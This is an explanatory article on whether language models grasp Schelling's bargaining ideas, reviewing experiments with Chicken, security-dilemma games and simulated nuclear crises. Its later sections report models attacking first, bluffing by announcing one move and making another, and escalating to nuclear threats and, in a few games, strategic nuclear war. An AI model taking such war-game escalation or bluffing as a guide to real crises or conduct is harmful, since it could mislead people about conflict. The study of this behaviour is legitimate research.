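# Whether language models understand credible commitment, costly signaling and brinkmanship

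## How threats and promises become believable, and what a test of understanding must show

Credible commitment, costly signaling and brinkmanship are ideas from bargaining theory, which studies people, firms and states whose outcomes depend on one another's choices. A credible commitment is a threat or promise that others believe because whoever made it will have a reason to carry it out, or no other choice. A costly signal is an act that reveals something about the sender because a different kind of sender would lose too much by doing it. Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first.

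The American economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of this theory in the 1950s and 1960s. He had nuclear-armed states in mind, though many of his examples involve house buyers, truck drivers and children. Researchers have since put language models into similar situations, from games described in two lines to simulated nuclear crises. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing. Those collections include a great deal about Schelling, so it is hard to tell a model that can use his ideas from one that can only repeat them.

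### Why saying so is not enough

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) treated most conflicts as bargaining, in which what one side can get depends on what the other decides. Even enemies usually share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. This shared interest makes threats hard to believe, because an adversary knows that a government threatening war over a small territory would also be hurting itself.

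*The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, compares the American commitment to defend California with the commitment to defend France. Nobody doubted that American troops would fight for California, but some Frenchmen doubted that they would fight for France, and repeating the pledge could not resolve that doubt. "Saying so, unfortunately, does not make it true," Schelling wrote, and even a true statement may not be believed.

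A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, so a commuter who would rather have a seat than a faster train gives the seat the higher payoff. A threat is an announced harmful response to something the other player might do, such as a parent withholding dessert if a child's room is messy. A promise is an announced rewarding response, such as dessert if the room is clean. Some threats need no special support because the threatener would want to carry them out anyway, but a threat is harder to make believable if the threatener would rather not carry it out when the time comes.

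*Strategic moves and commitment*, a chapter of an online course in behavioral economics, gives an example of a threat that fails. A customer threatens to complain if a company provides bad service. Complaining is a nuisance, so after bad service the customer gets −1 from complaining and 1 from letting it go. The company gets 2 from bad service without a complaint and 1 from good service. The chapter solves the game by reasoning backward from the last move. The customer will not complain after bad service, and the company can predict this, so it provides bad service despite the threat.

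Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer can insist that $16,000 is the limit, but the seller knows the buyer would pay $18,000 rather than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. A price of $16,001 would now cost the buyer $21,001 in all, more than the house is worth, while a price of $16,000 still leaves a gain of $4,000. The seller can take the offer or lose the sale. The buyer still makes the same claim, but now has a reason to stand by it, and the seller can inspect the bet.

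Schelling noted that the trick has limits. The seller might find the third party and pay a modest sum to cancel the bet. Both sides might also bind themselves at the same time. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by post in a country where a signed offer is final. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, they are committed to incompatible prices and there is no sale.

### The driver without a steering wheel

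This logic is easiest to see in the game of Chicken. Russell, in *Common sense and nuclear warfare*, described Chicken as a sport of reckless young men and compared the nuclear powers' conduct to it. Two drivers race toward each other along the middle of a road. Each wants the other to swerve, and both do worst if neither swerves. The payoffs are as follows, with driver A's first in each pair.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
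|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to swerve, A does best to go straight, because it gets 1 rather than 0. If A expects B to go straight, A does best to swerve, because it gets −1 rather than −10. The same holds for B.

The game therefore has two equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice: A goes straight and B swerves, or A swerves and B goes straight. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. Driving on the right is an everyday example, since nobody gains by moving to the left while everyone else stays on the right. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits John Nash with proposing equilibrium in 1951 as a general solution for games. Equilibrium alone does not determine who wins in Chicken, because each driver prefers a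 different equilibrium and the payoffs in the table give no basis for selecting one.

Now suppose that A pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window while B is watching. A can no longer swerve, so the top row of the table is gone. B now gets −1 for swerving or −10 for going straight, so B swerves and A collects 1. A wins because B saw A give up the option to swerve.

If B does not see A get rid of the wheel, the commitment cannot help A and may leave A much worse off, because B will do whatever B was going to do anyway. If B was going to swerve, A gets 1, but A would have got the same 1 by keeping the wheel and driving straight. If B was going to go straight, A gets −10 and has lost the chance to swerve at the last moment for −1.

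Throwing out the wheel also works only if A can't replace it. If B sees the wheel fly out but knows that A keeps a spare under the seat, B can reason that A would rather fit the spare, swerve and lose 1 than crash and lose 10. The gesture hasn't changed A's incentives. A radio message in which A merely claims to have thrown the wheel away doesn't change them either. Such a message is cheap talk, meaning that A loses nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can be useful between people who want the same thing, but in Chicken a driver who means to swerve has every reason to send the same message as one who doesn't.

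A player who has only learned that "removing the wheel wins" will get the first of these cases right and the others wrong.

### Showing resolve

The steering wheel works by changing what A can do, but often the question is what kind of opponent one is facing. Resolve is how much a party will risk or suffer rather than give way. A tenant who would move out rather than pay a higher rent has more resolve than one who would complain and pay. Resolve is hard to observe, and *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) explains that declaring it does not help, because a state that would back down has the same incentive to say it will fight as one that would fight.

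A costly signal is one way to make a claim believable. By offering a ten-year guarantee, a manufacturer gives buyers evidence that its washing machines are reliable, because a maker of bad machines would go broke on repairs. Buyers would learn nothing from the guarantee if makers of good and bad machines could afford it equally well, however expensive it was.

In 1997, the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal, sinking costs and tying hands. Sinking costs means giving up something at the outset that can't be recovered whatever happens later. Someone who flies across the country for a job interview has spent the fare whether or not an offer follows, so the employer can infer some real interest. Tying hands means arranging to lose something if one later goes back on one's word. A smoker who promises to quit and gives a friend $500 to keep in case of a relapse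 loses nothing as long as he keeps the promise. An audience cost is a form of tying hands in which a leader's own public or other observers penalize the leader for making a threat and then dropping it. Similarly, if a father announces in front of all his children that he is taking the tablet away for a week, then hands it back after an hour, they will be less likely to believe his next threat.

Tying hands can lead to war, although it may look like the better option because a government loses nothing if its threat succeeds. Sawada and colleagues explain that if the penalty for retreat is large enough, even a government with little resolve will fight rather than accept it, so a challenge that might have ended in a concession ends in war. Their review of the empirical work also finds more evidence that audience costs exist than that they are usually large enough to bind anyone.

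Real actions rarely fall into a single category. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure rivals who fear its AI, gives the example of mobilizing troops. Mobilizing is expensive, so it shows a willingness to pay. It also improves the country's chances of winning a war, which changes its incentives if the crisis gets worse.

A costly act does not always mean high resolve. Sawada and colleagues analyze a government that commits, before it knows its own resolve, to a rule for which costly action it will later take. If high resolve is likely enough, the best such rule has the government take a costly action when its resolve turns out to be low and do nothing when it is high. An adversary who had memorized the maxim that costly action shows high resolve would mistake this government's low resolve for high and its high resolve for low.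 The maxim summarizes ordinary cases fairly well, but unusual ones require the reasoning behind it.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Some threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would also be disastrous for the person making them. In the *Strategy of Conflict* chapter on risk, one person in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. The other reasonably doesn't believe this, so the first person starts rocking the boat. The rocking is frightening because the boat may tip over even if neither of them wants it to. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, meaning a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control.

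Using such threats deliberately is brinkmanship. The word is older than Schelling's book, and Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017) traces it to the American politician Adlai Stevenson. Schelling described the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite every effort to stay up, and drag down anyone on the same rope. He rejected the image of a sharp cliff edge where one stands firmly and chooses whether to jump.

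A threat that leaves something to chance requires the speaker to give up some control over the outcome, a condition that is easy to miss. A government that says "We may retaliate, or we may not" but keeps the choice for itself is closer to admitting that it has made no commitment, and its adversary will guess that it will prefer to avoid disaster when the moment comes. The uncertainty has to come from somewhere else, such as a false alarm, a misread order, or a local war that grows in ways neither government can foresee. Schelling thought that a threat of a one-in-twenty chance of general war might be believable where a threat of certain war was not, and it leaves a nineteen-in-twenty chance of avoiding that war if the threat fails. How much risk each side should tolerate depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

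### Four things an experimenter can check

In this section, "understand" refers to abilities that show up in a language model's behavior, with no claim about inner experience. Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and some of the disagreement concerns consciousness, which an experiment on bargaining does not need to address. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) similarly treats understanding as a kind of competence. On its account, a historian who understands a war has compact models of motives and pressures, and can use them to work out what would have happened if some event had gone differently.

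An experimenter can test whether a model can explain a concept such as credible commitment, whether it changes its behavior in the predicted direction when the incentives change, whether it correctly interprets the same tactic when an opponent uses it, and whether it makes the same choice when only the story changes.

Stating the concept is the easiest evidence of understanding to check, and the weakest. A model asked about commitment might correctly reply that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself," but that sentence comes from Schelling's 1956 essay, which he reprinted in the 1960 book and quoted again in a short recollection, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*. Copies of the essay are on the open web, a University at Buffalo site hosts the commitment chapter of *Arms and Influence*, and teaching notes retell the steering-wheel story. These texts are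 very probably in the training data of large models, though few developers publish enough detail to prove it for a given model. A model can therefore produce the sentence, or the approved answer to the steering-wheel puzzle, by continuing a familiar text. Versions of the puzzle in which the other driver doesn't see the wheel thrown away, or there is a spare under the seat, are better questions because the familiar answer is wrong.

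A good definition is decent evidence that a person understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to hold language models to a stricter standard. Exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, which a few well-chosen questions can rule out. A model may misunderstand it in ways no student would, in which case even a perfect exam answer is little guarantee that the model understands.

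"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from game theory, literary technique and psychological bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. When they had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, they misjudged a little over a quarter of the examples, compared with the half they would get wrong by guessing. They also failed about 40 percent of the time when they had to construct or repair an example. The figures pool the three subjects, so they don't show how the models did on game theory alone, and newer models have since replaced all seven. The paper concludes that people who know the concepts would not make these mistakes, but it bases this on a reading of sample failures. The gap between defining concepts and using them is still a good reason to test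 the two separately.

Changing the incentives comes closer to testing whether a model can use the theory. In the original Chicken table, a crash has a payoff of −10. If *p* is the chance that the other driver goes straight, going straight has an expected payoff of 1 − 11*p* and swerving has one of −*p*, so going straight is better only when *p* is below 10 percent. If the crash payoff is changed to −2, the expected payoff of going straight becomes 1 − 3*p*, and going straight is better whenever *p* is below 50 percent. A driver who puts the chance at 30 percent should therefore swerve in the first game and go straight in the second. The incentive response is the change in a player's behavior when rules or payoffs change, compared with the change that theory predicts. Behavior can change in the predicted direction but by the wrong amount, so an experiment should report both direction and size.

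Announcements make understanding harder to measure, because a model playing Chicken may say it will go straight and then swerve. This signal-action gap, the difference between what a player announces and what it then does, looks like confusion but may be an ordinary bluff. It is more informative to test whether the gap shrinks when the rules heavily penalize broken announcements.

A test should also check whether the model can read an opponent's commitments. Suppose the model is driver B in a game of chicken and sees driver A throw the steering wheel out of the window. It should swerve. If A only claims over the radio to have thrown the wheel out, or has a spare under the seat, the model should give the gesture much less weight. A model could handle its own threats well and still believe every empty threat from an opponent. It could also read the opponent correctly and still choose badly.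 *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports that models often contain useful information about a game but fail to use it reliably when choosing a move. It therefore makes sense to ask a model what it expects the opponent to do and to record its own move separately.

The last ability concerns surface framing, which is the story, labels, wording or language in which a game is presented. A game about two drivers can be retold as one about two firms in a price war or two governments in a border dispute. If the players, their information, their choices and their payoffs stay the same, the change is a payoff-preserving reframing. A player who understands the game's structure then has no strategic reason to choose differently.

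A story about nuclear war may bring in values that the payoff table leaves out. A model that refuses to risk a million imaginary lives for one point may understand the game but also be weighing those values. Experimenters can reduce this problem by stating that the numbers include everything the player cares about, but they can't force a person or a model to accept that. Schelling treated rational play as a benchmark for studying actual behavior and warned that it might turn out to be a caricature. Researchers therefore need to explain why a model departed from the benchmark before they count the departure as a failure to understand.

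Consistent choices across retellings of a game can also mislead. A model that always goes straight would make the same choice in every retelling, whether the penalty for a crash was 2 or 2,000. This is plausible, because the survey of earlier work in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes more capable models as settling into increasingly deterministic play. An experiment that varies only the story cannot distinguish such a model from one that bases its choices on the payoffs, so it must also vary the payoffs for the same model.

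## Chicken and the security dilemma without a story

A driver in Chicken chooses whether to risk a crash, and a government practicing brinkmanship also chooses how big a risk to run. That choice can settle a dispute. Suppose two governments claim the same island, which is worth 10 to one and 20 to the other. Giving it up is worth 0 to either government, and a war is worth −100. If a government stands firm while the chance of war is *r*, and its rival gives way unless war comes first, it gets the island with probability 1 − *r* and loses 100 with probability *r*.

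For the government that values the island at 10, standing firm is worth 10(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, or 10 − 110*r*. This is better than giving up the island only if *r* is below 10/110, about 9 percent. For the government that values it at 20, standing firm is worth 20 − 120*r*, so it will accept a risk of up to 20/120, about 17 percent. These limits are the two governments' critical risks. The table gives the value of standing firm at three levels of risk.

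| Chance of war | Government that values the island at 10 | Government that values the island at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 14 |
| 12% | −3.2 | 5.6 |
| 20% | −12 | −4 |

At a 5 percent risk of war, both governments stand firm, and at 20 percent both would rather give up the island. At 12 percent, only the government that values the island at 20 stands firm, so it wins. Its rival would not have believed a threat of certain war.

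The tactic depends on judging the rival's limit correctly. If both governments value the island at 20, a 12 percent risk makes neither of them back down, and they run it without gaining anything. The limits also depend on how bad the disaster is. If war costs 200, they fall to about 5 and 9 percent. A player who understands brinkmanship should therefore take less risk when the disaster gets worse and more when the prize gets bigger.

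### Timid, or close to equilibrium?

In Chicken the risk comes from the other driver's choice. In the steering-wheel example, where a crash gives each driver a payoff of −10, swerving and going straight are worth the same if the other driver has a 10 percent chance of going straight. If both drivers choose at random and go straight 10 percent of the time, either option is worth −0.1, so neither driver can gain by changing. This is the game's mixed equilibrium, "mixed" meaning that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. On average, two such drivers both swerve in 81 games out of 100 and crash in one.

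A model that swerves nine times in ten may look timid but still be playing the equilibrium strategy. Whether it is timid depends on how bad a crash is. If each player loses *C* in a crash and the other payoffs stay the same, the equilibrium probability of going straight is 1/*C*. That is 50 percent when the loss is 2 and 1 percent when it is 100.

The largest of the experiments, Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, put 25 models from seven developers through 38 standard games in 51,906 trials. A trial was one complete match, usually of ten rounds. The prompt explained the rules and payoffs in sentences, gave the number of rounds and listed what had happened so far. It labeled the options with neutral letter pairs such as J and F, and shuffled their order, so that a model could not choose by reacting to a word like "swerve."

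Four of the games tested risk: Chicken, a version of Chicken with a costlier crash, a signaling game in which one player has private information, and a cheap-talk game. Affonso measured risk-taking by how often a model chose the risky option in the two Chicken games. Twenty of the 25 models chose it in less than 9 percent of rounds. The models differed far more in their willingness to cooperate, which ranged from 1.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso suggests that the models take few risks because training penalizes extreme outputs.

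That may be right, but the mixed equilibrium is a rival explanation, and the published results don't show which is correct. The supplement gives numerical payoffs for many of the games but describes Chicken only in words. If the penalty for a crash was 10, a model that went straight 9 percent of the time was close to equilibrium. If the penalty was 2, the same model was very timid, and if it was 100, the model was reckless. The cutoff of 0.09 also groups models that went straight fairly often with models that may never have done so.

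The index combines the two versions of Chicken, and Affonso reports no separate rates. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models went straight less often when the crash was worse, as they should if they respond to incentives. Affonso also gives no separate results for the signaling and cheap-talk games, which bear most directly on whether models understand messages.

A single average also hides how a model's play depends on its opponent. The mixed equilibrium describes one game between drivers who know nothing about each other, but these matches lasted ten rounds, so a model could learn. The models played Chicken against four fixed computer strategies, and the cheaper ones also played each other. A model that notices its opponent always swerves should go straight in nearly every round, while against an opponent that always goes straight it should always swerve. Two models that both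 keep swerving may even be cooperating, each holding back because the other could retaliate.

The results for the most capable models also rest on few matches. Nine of these models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each opponent only once in each game. With four opponents and two versions of Chicken, that makes eight matches per model, or 14 if the study's three all-purpose opponents played too. Over eight ten-round matches, a model that truly went straight 10 percent of the time could easily be measured at anywhere from 3 to 17 percent. Affonso also registered plans to add cover stories to the games but did not run them at scale, so the study can't show whether models would take the same risks if the games were about drivers or governments instead of the letters J and F.

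*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct answer from a smaller experiment, which used a single round of Chicken with the same payoffs as the steering-wheel example. Five models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Google's Gemma 4 31B) were each asked ten times per condition for the probability with which they would choose each option. In the plain version, the models mostly answered that they would swerve 90 percent of the time, which is the mixed equilibrium.

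So low risk-taking in Chicken isn't necessarily timidity. But the evidence is limited, because a model can state the right probabilities by recalling or solving a standard exercise, and Kundu and colleagues did not vary the penalty for a crash. If a model had given a 90 percent chance of swerving when the penalty was 10 and 99 percent when it was 100, that would have been much better evidence that it was using the payoffs.

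The researchers did vary what the models knew about their opponent. In most of the experiment, the prompt included a score from 0 to 100 percent for how similarly the two players reasoned, and said that the other player could see the score too. Almost any score made the models swerve more, usually every time. Some increase is defensible, because a driver who expects the other to reason similarly has more to fear from going straight. Such a large increase is harder to justify, because in the researchers' own theory of similar players, each driver still goes straight about 3 percent of the time at a similarity of 50 percent, and swerves every time only at 100 percent.

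The models made a more revealing mistake when the score was zero. Gemma went straight every time, and Gemini did so 30 percent of the time, because they reasoned that a completely different opponent would not make the same choice. But the opponent had the same information and could reason the same way about them. Two copies of Gemma playing this way would crash in every game and lose 10 each.

### When the payoffs change

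Kundu and colleagues did change the payoffs in another game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the standard version, players got 2 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got 0.

Suppose a player thinks the opponent will copy its choice with probability *s* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50 percent. If mutual cooperation is worth 5 instead of 2, the threshold falls to 20 percent, and if it is worth 10, to 10 percent. Multiplying every payoff by the same number should not change the threshold.

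Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma followed this pattern fairly well. In the standard game, they began to cooperate fully at a similarity score between 60 and 80 percent. With the larger rewards for cooperation, they came close to full cooperation starting at a score between 10 and 30 percent. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10, which doesn't change the best strategy, had little effect on their behavior. Together, these results are good evidence that the models were responding to incentives.

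The other two models did not follow the pattern. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every similarity score and with every set of payoffs. That is defensible, since philosophers disagree about whether a player should treat its own choice as evidence of what a similar player will do, and a player who rejects the idea should always defect. In the standard game, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a similarity of 80 percent but stopped cooperating at higher scores, which is harder to defend because neither side of that dispute recommends it.

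These experiments asked models for probabilities, but models can be much more extreme when they have to pick a move. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, play single rounds of Chicken against one another. The medium-sized version of IBM's Granite 4.1 went straight in 96 percent of rounds, while the smaller and larger versions never did.

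None of the three models mixed its moves in proportions close to the 10 percent equilibrium, but the cautious ones did well. On a scale from 0 to 100, the small Granite model scored 87.5, the best of the ten, and the large one scored 87.3. The daring one scored 69.6, the lowest. Enough of the other models went straight that always swerving was the better choice against this group, whether or not a model that did so had worked that out. In a group that nearly always swerved, it would have missed points it could have earned by going straight. Judging whether a model is timid therefore requires considering its opponents as well as the payoffs.

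Mammadli and colleagues also measured how many repetitions such comparisons need. The share of differences between models that they could reliably detect kept rising until about 150 repetitions of each match, and they ran 300. Their models are smaller than the best ones in Affonso's study and their matches lasted one round instead of ten, so the number doesn't apply exactly to that study. Still, the finding is a good reason not to rank the frontier models' risk-taking on single trials.

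### Attack or wait

Chicken is a poor model of some conflicts because its worst outcome is a collision. When two countries fear a surprise attack from each other, each might prefer peace but strike first because it would rather fight than be caught unprepared. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, because what one state does to make itself safer makes the other less safe.

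*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) reduces the security dilemma to a simple game. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. An agent does best if it attacks while the other does nothing. The next best outcome is that both do nothing, followed by both attacking, and the worst is to do nothing while the other attacks. An agent that expects an attack should therefore attack too, whereas a driver in Chicken who expects the other to go straight should swerve.

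The prompt had no countries or story, but its options were labeled "ATTACK" and "DO_NOTHING," which are much less neutral than J and F. Chupilkin ranked the outcomes instead of assigning them numbers so that the results wouldn't depend on an arbitrary set of payoffs. But nobody can calculate a critical risk from a ranking, so the game can show whether behavior moved in the right direction but seldom whether it moved by the right amount.

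In the baseline game, the agents did not know how many periods the game would last, although the program always stopped after ten. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third agent, telling the two agents there were exactly ten periods, or letting them send public messages. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini each played 20 games in each setup. The paper doesn't give version numbers for Sonnet or Gemini. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in war.

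| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

The baseline rate of 65 percent is weak evidence of whether the models understand the game, because theory allows for both peace and war. Attacking at once is better if each agent expects the other to attack. But if each expects a long peace and payoffs add up over time, waiting may be better, because an attack ends the game and forfeits all later payoffs. The models divided along these lines. GPT-5 wrote that "attacking guarantees I avoid the worst payoff," while Sonnet described giving up a stream of good outcomes for a single better one.

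Of the 52 baseline wars, 51 began in the first period and the other in the second, so most decisions to go to war came before the agents had any experience of each other. The game therefore tests a model's initial assumptions about an opponent more than its reactions to the opponent's behavior.

### What happened when the end was known

Telling the agents that there would be ten periods led to war in all 80 games, the clearest response to incentives in the experiment. Theory predicts this because the last period has no future peace to protect. Attacking is then better whatever the other agent does, so two agents who got that far should both attack. Sonnet is the most striking case, going from no wars in 20 games to 20 in 20. It can't simply have been avoiding the word "attack" earlier, since it attacked readily once it knew when the game would end.

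The timing of the wars is less clear evidence. Sixty of the 80 began in the first period. The models often explained this by reasoning that both agents would attack in period ten, so there was no point in waiting in period nine, and so on back to the first. Gemini followed these steps and concluded that attacking from the beginning was the only rational plan.

This argument is standard for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which play continues after a defection. Here an attack ends the game, which can change the result. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points in each period and the points add up. Two agents who wait for nine periods and both attack in the tenth get 19 points each, while an agent that attacks in the first period gets at most 3. Neither agent gains by attacking before the tenth period, since an attack in the ninth would also bring 19 points and any earlier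 attack would bring fewer. Waiting until the tenth period is therefore an equilibrium, but so is attacking at once.

If the ranking instead applies to the game as a whole, with a single payoff at the end, the backward argument works and both agents should attack immediately. The prompt didn't specify which was meant. Gemini may have used the whole-game reading, or it may have repeated the usual solution to a familiar type of problem without checking whether the rules still supported it. Giving the agents numerical payoffs for each period, and then changing only the numbers, would distinguish these explanations.

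The models' explanations can't settle the matter. Chupilkin found that 27.3 percent of the private explanations in this version used backward reasoning, compared with 1.2 percent in the baseline, which shows that the new information registered. But the prompt asked for the action before the reasoning, so a model that followed that order wrote its explanation after its choice. Some models, however, also reason before they write anything visible.

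In Affonso's study, the models were also told how many rounds there would be. Across ten games of cooperation, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, when defecting could no longer bring retaliation. GPT-4.1 dropped from 47.1 percent to 1.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, cooperated 58.9 percent of the time in both rounds.

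Yet a Sonnet model started a war in every Chupilkin game with a known end. The two studies used different games, labels and opponents, and possibly different versions of Sonnet. Affonso suggests that Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, or may just not be inclined to reason backward when deciding whether to cooperate. The Sonnet in Chupilkin's experiment had no trouble reasoning backward. Neither study alone is enough to conclude that Sonnet does or doesn't understand what a final round means.

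### A third agent, and messages nobody had read

Adding a third agent raised the rate of war from 65 to 81.3 percent. This also matches theory, because an agent that waits now has to trust two others. But part of the increase would have happened even if each agent behaved as before, because there is one more agent that might attack.

GPT-5 Mini's baseline games, for example, stayed peaceful 25 percent of the time, as expected if each of two copies independently attacked half the time. With three such copies, war would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent even if each copy attacked no more often than before. The actual rate was 95 percent, or 19 games out of 20, where the calculation predicts 17 or 18. Chance could easily explain the difference. The assumption that copies choose independently seems reasonable, since it predicts about 26 baseline wars with a single attacker across the four models,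 and there were 25.

The same calculation for all four models explains about 6 of the 16 percentage points by which war increased. Most of the rest comes from Sonnet, which behaved differently with three agents. Its copies never attacked in the baseline, so adding another copy with the same habits would have led to no wars, but six of its 20 three-agent games ended in war. These wars probably began after the first period, because six wars in this version did, and the 59 that began in the first period match the total for the other three models. In some games Sonnet described period ten as a "natural focal point" for attacking, although nobody had told it that the game would end there.

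Messages had the opposite effect, reducing war from 65 to 42.5 percent. If the game lasted only one period, in theory messages should make no difference, because even an agent that planned to attack would promise peace. But in a game of unknown length, where both peace and war can be equilibria, messages might help two agents settle on peace. Chupilkin concludes that messages reduced war by letting the agents signal their intentions and build trust.

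The timing of the wars makes that explanation doubtful. According to the paper, agents could read each other's messages only in later periods. In this version, 33 of the 34 wars began in the first period, compared with 51 of 52 in the baseline. The whole reduction therefore happened before any agent had read a message, so what the other agent said can't have caused it.

The agents may have waited because they expected to be able to talk later, which would be a sensible response to the new rule. Or the mention of public messages may have made the situation sound more cooperative, in which case the agents were responding to the wording. A version that announced the message channel but never delivered the messages could show whether their content had any effect. A version that delivered them before the first move would let the content influence play from the start.

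Some of the messages were sophisticated. GPT-5 proposed that any agent planning to attack should announce it one period in advance, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack. But nothing in the rules enforced the proposal, so an agent could agree to it and attack anyway. The experiment could hardly have shown whether such promises kept the peace, because war was rare after the first period even without messages. Of the games that survived the first period, only one of 29 in the baseline later ended in war, compared with one of 47 with messages.

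## Three models in simulated nuclear crises

A government in a crisis can announce one thing and do another, and it can escalate toward war in small steps. The game of Chicken allows neither, because the drivers choose between only two moves and don't communicate. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, built a game that allows both and had three language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

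Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, designed the game partly to test whether models understand Schelling's ideas about commitment. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The 21 games lasted 329 turns in total, and the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

### How the game worked

The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology and more warheads, and State Beta has the bigger army. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, including its opponent's credibility, and predicted the opponent's next action. It then wrote a public signal of what it was going to do and chose an action, which didn't have to match the signal. The signal could include a conditional threat, such as a promise to retaliate if the other side advanced.

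The actions came from a ladder of 30 options, an idea that Payne took from the American strategist Herman Kahn. The models saw only verbal descriptions, while the program used a hidden number for each option. These are some of the options:

| Hidden value | Option | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions | From complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return to Start Line | Forces go back to where they were before the crisis |
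| 80 | Major Conventional Operations | A full-scale assault without nuclear weapons |
| 125 | Nuclear Signaling | An announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Aiming at major cities and demanding surrender |
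| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparing a strategic strike, with a last chance to give in |
| 1,000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and population centers |

Tactical nuclear weapons are for use against forces on or near a battlefield, and strategic ones are for use against an enemy's homeland.

Both sides moved at the same time. The side that took the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that got 5 points ahead won outright. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. A game also ended if one side surrendered or if both chose strategic nuclear war on the same turn.

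Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program had a 5, 10 or 15 percent chance of accidentally raising it by one to three rungs. The chance depended on how the model itself had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the model whose action was raised learned that it was an accident.

### Signaling, threatening and using nuclear weapons

At least one side engaged in nuclear signaling in every game, and both sides did so in 95 percent of games. Payne also reports that 95 percent of games reached 450 or above, which he counts as tactical use, and that 76 percent reached 850, the level of strategic threats. People soon confused the two 95 percent figures, which measure different things.

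King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to signaling in its title and to threats of nuclear strikes in its first sentence. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported 95 percent as the rate of nuclear weapons use. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* added that the models had launched strategic strikes three times, although two of those strikes were accidents.

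The 95 percent figure may overstate how often nuclear weapons were used, because it counts every game in which either side reached 450 or higher, and the options at 850 and 950 are threats. A model that jumped from conventional war to threatening cities would count as having used nuclear weapons. Payne mentions three cases in which a strategic threat came before any tactical use, but he doesn't say how many games included a detonation.

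The table shows how often each model reached each level, as a percentage of its 14 appearances. A game against itself counts as two.

| Level reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 (signaling) | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| 450 (counted as tactical use) | 86 | 79 | 64 |
| 850 (strategic threat) | 64 | 29 | 36 |
| 1,000 (strategic war) | 0 | 7 | 14 |

GPT-5.2's 14 percent comes from two games, in which it chose 950 and 725 and accidents escalated those choices to strategic nuclear war. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2's game against itself was the only one in which neither side reached 450. It lasted all 40 turns, and neither side went past 125.

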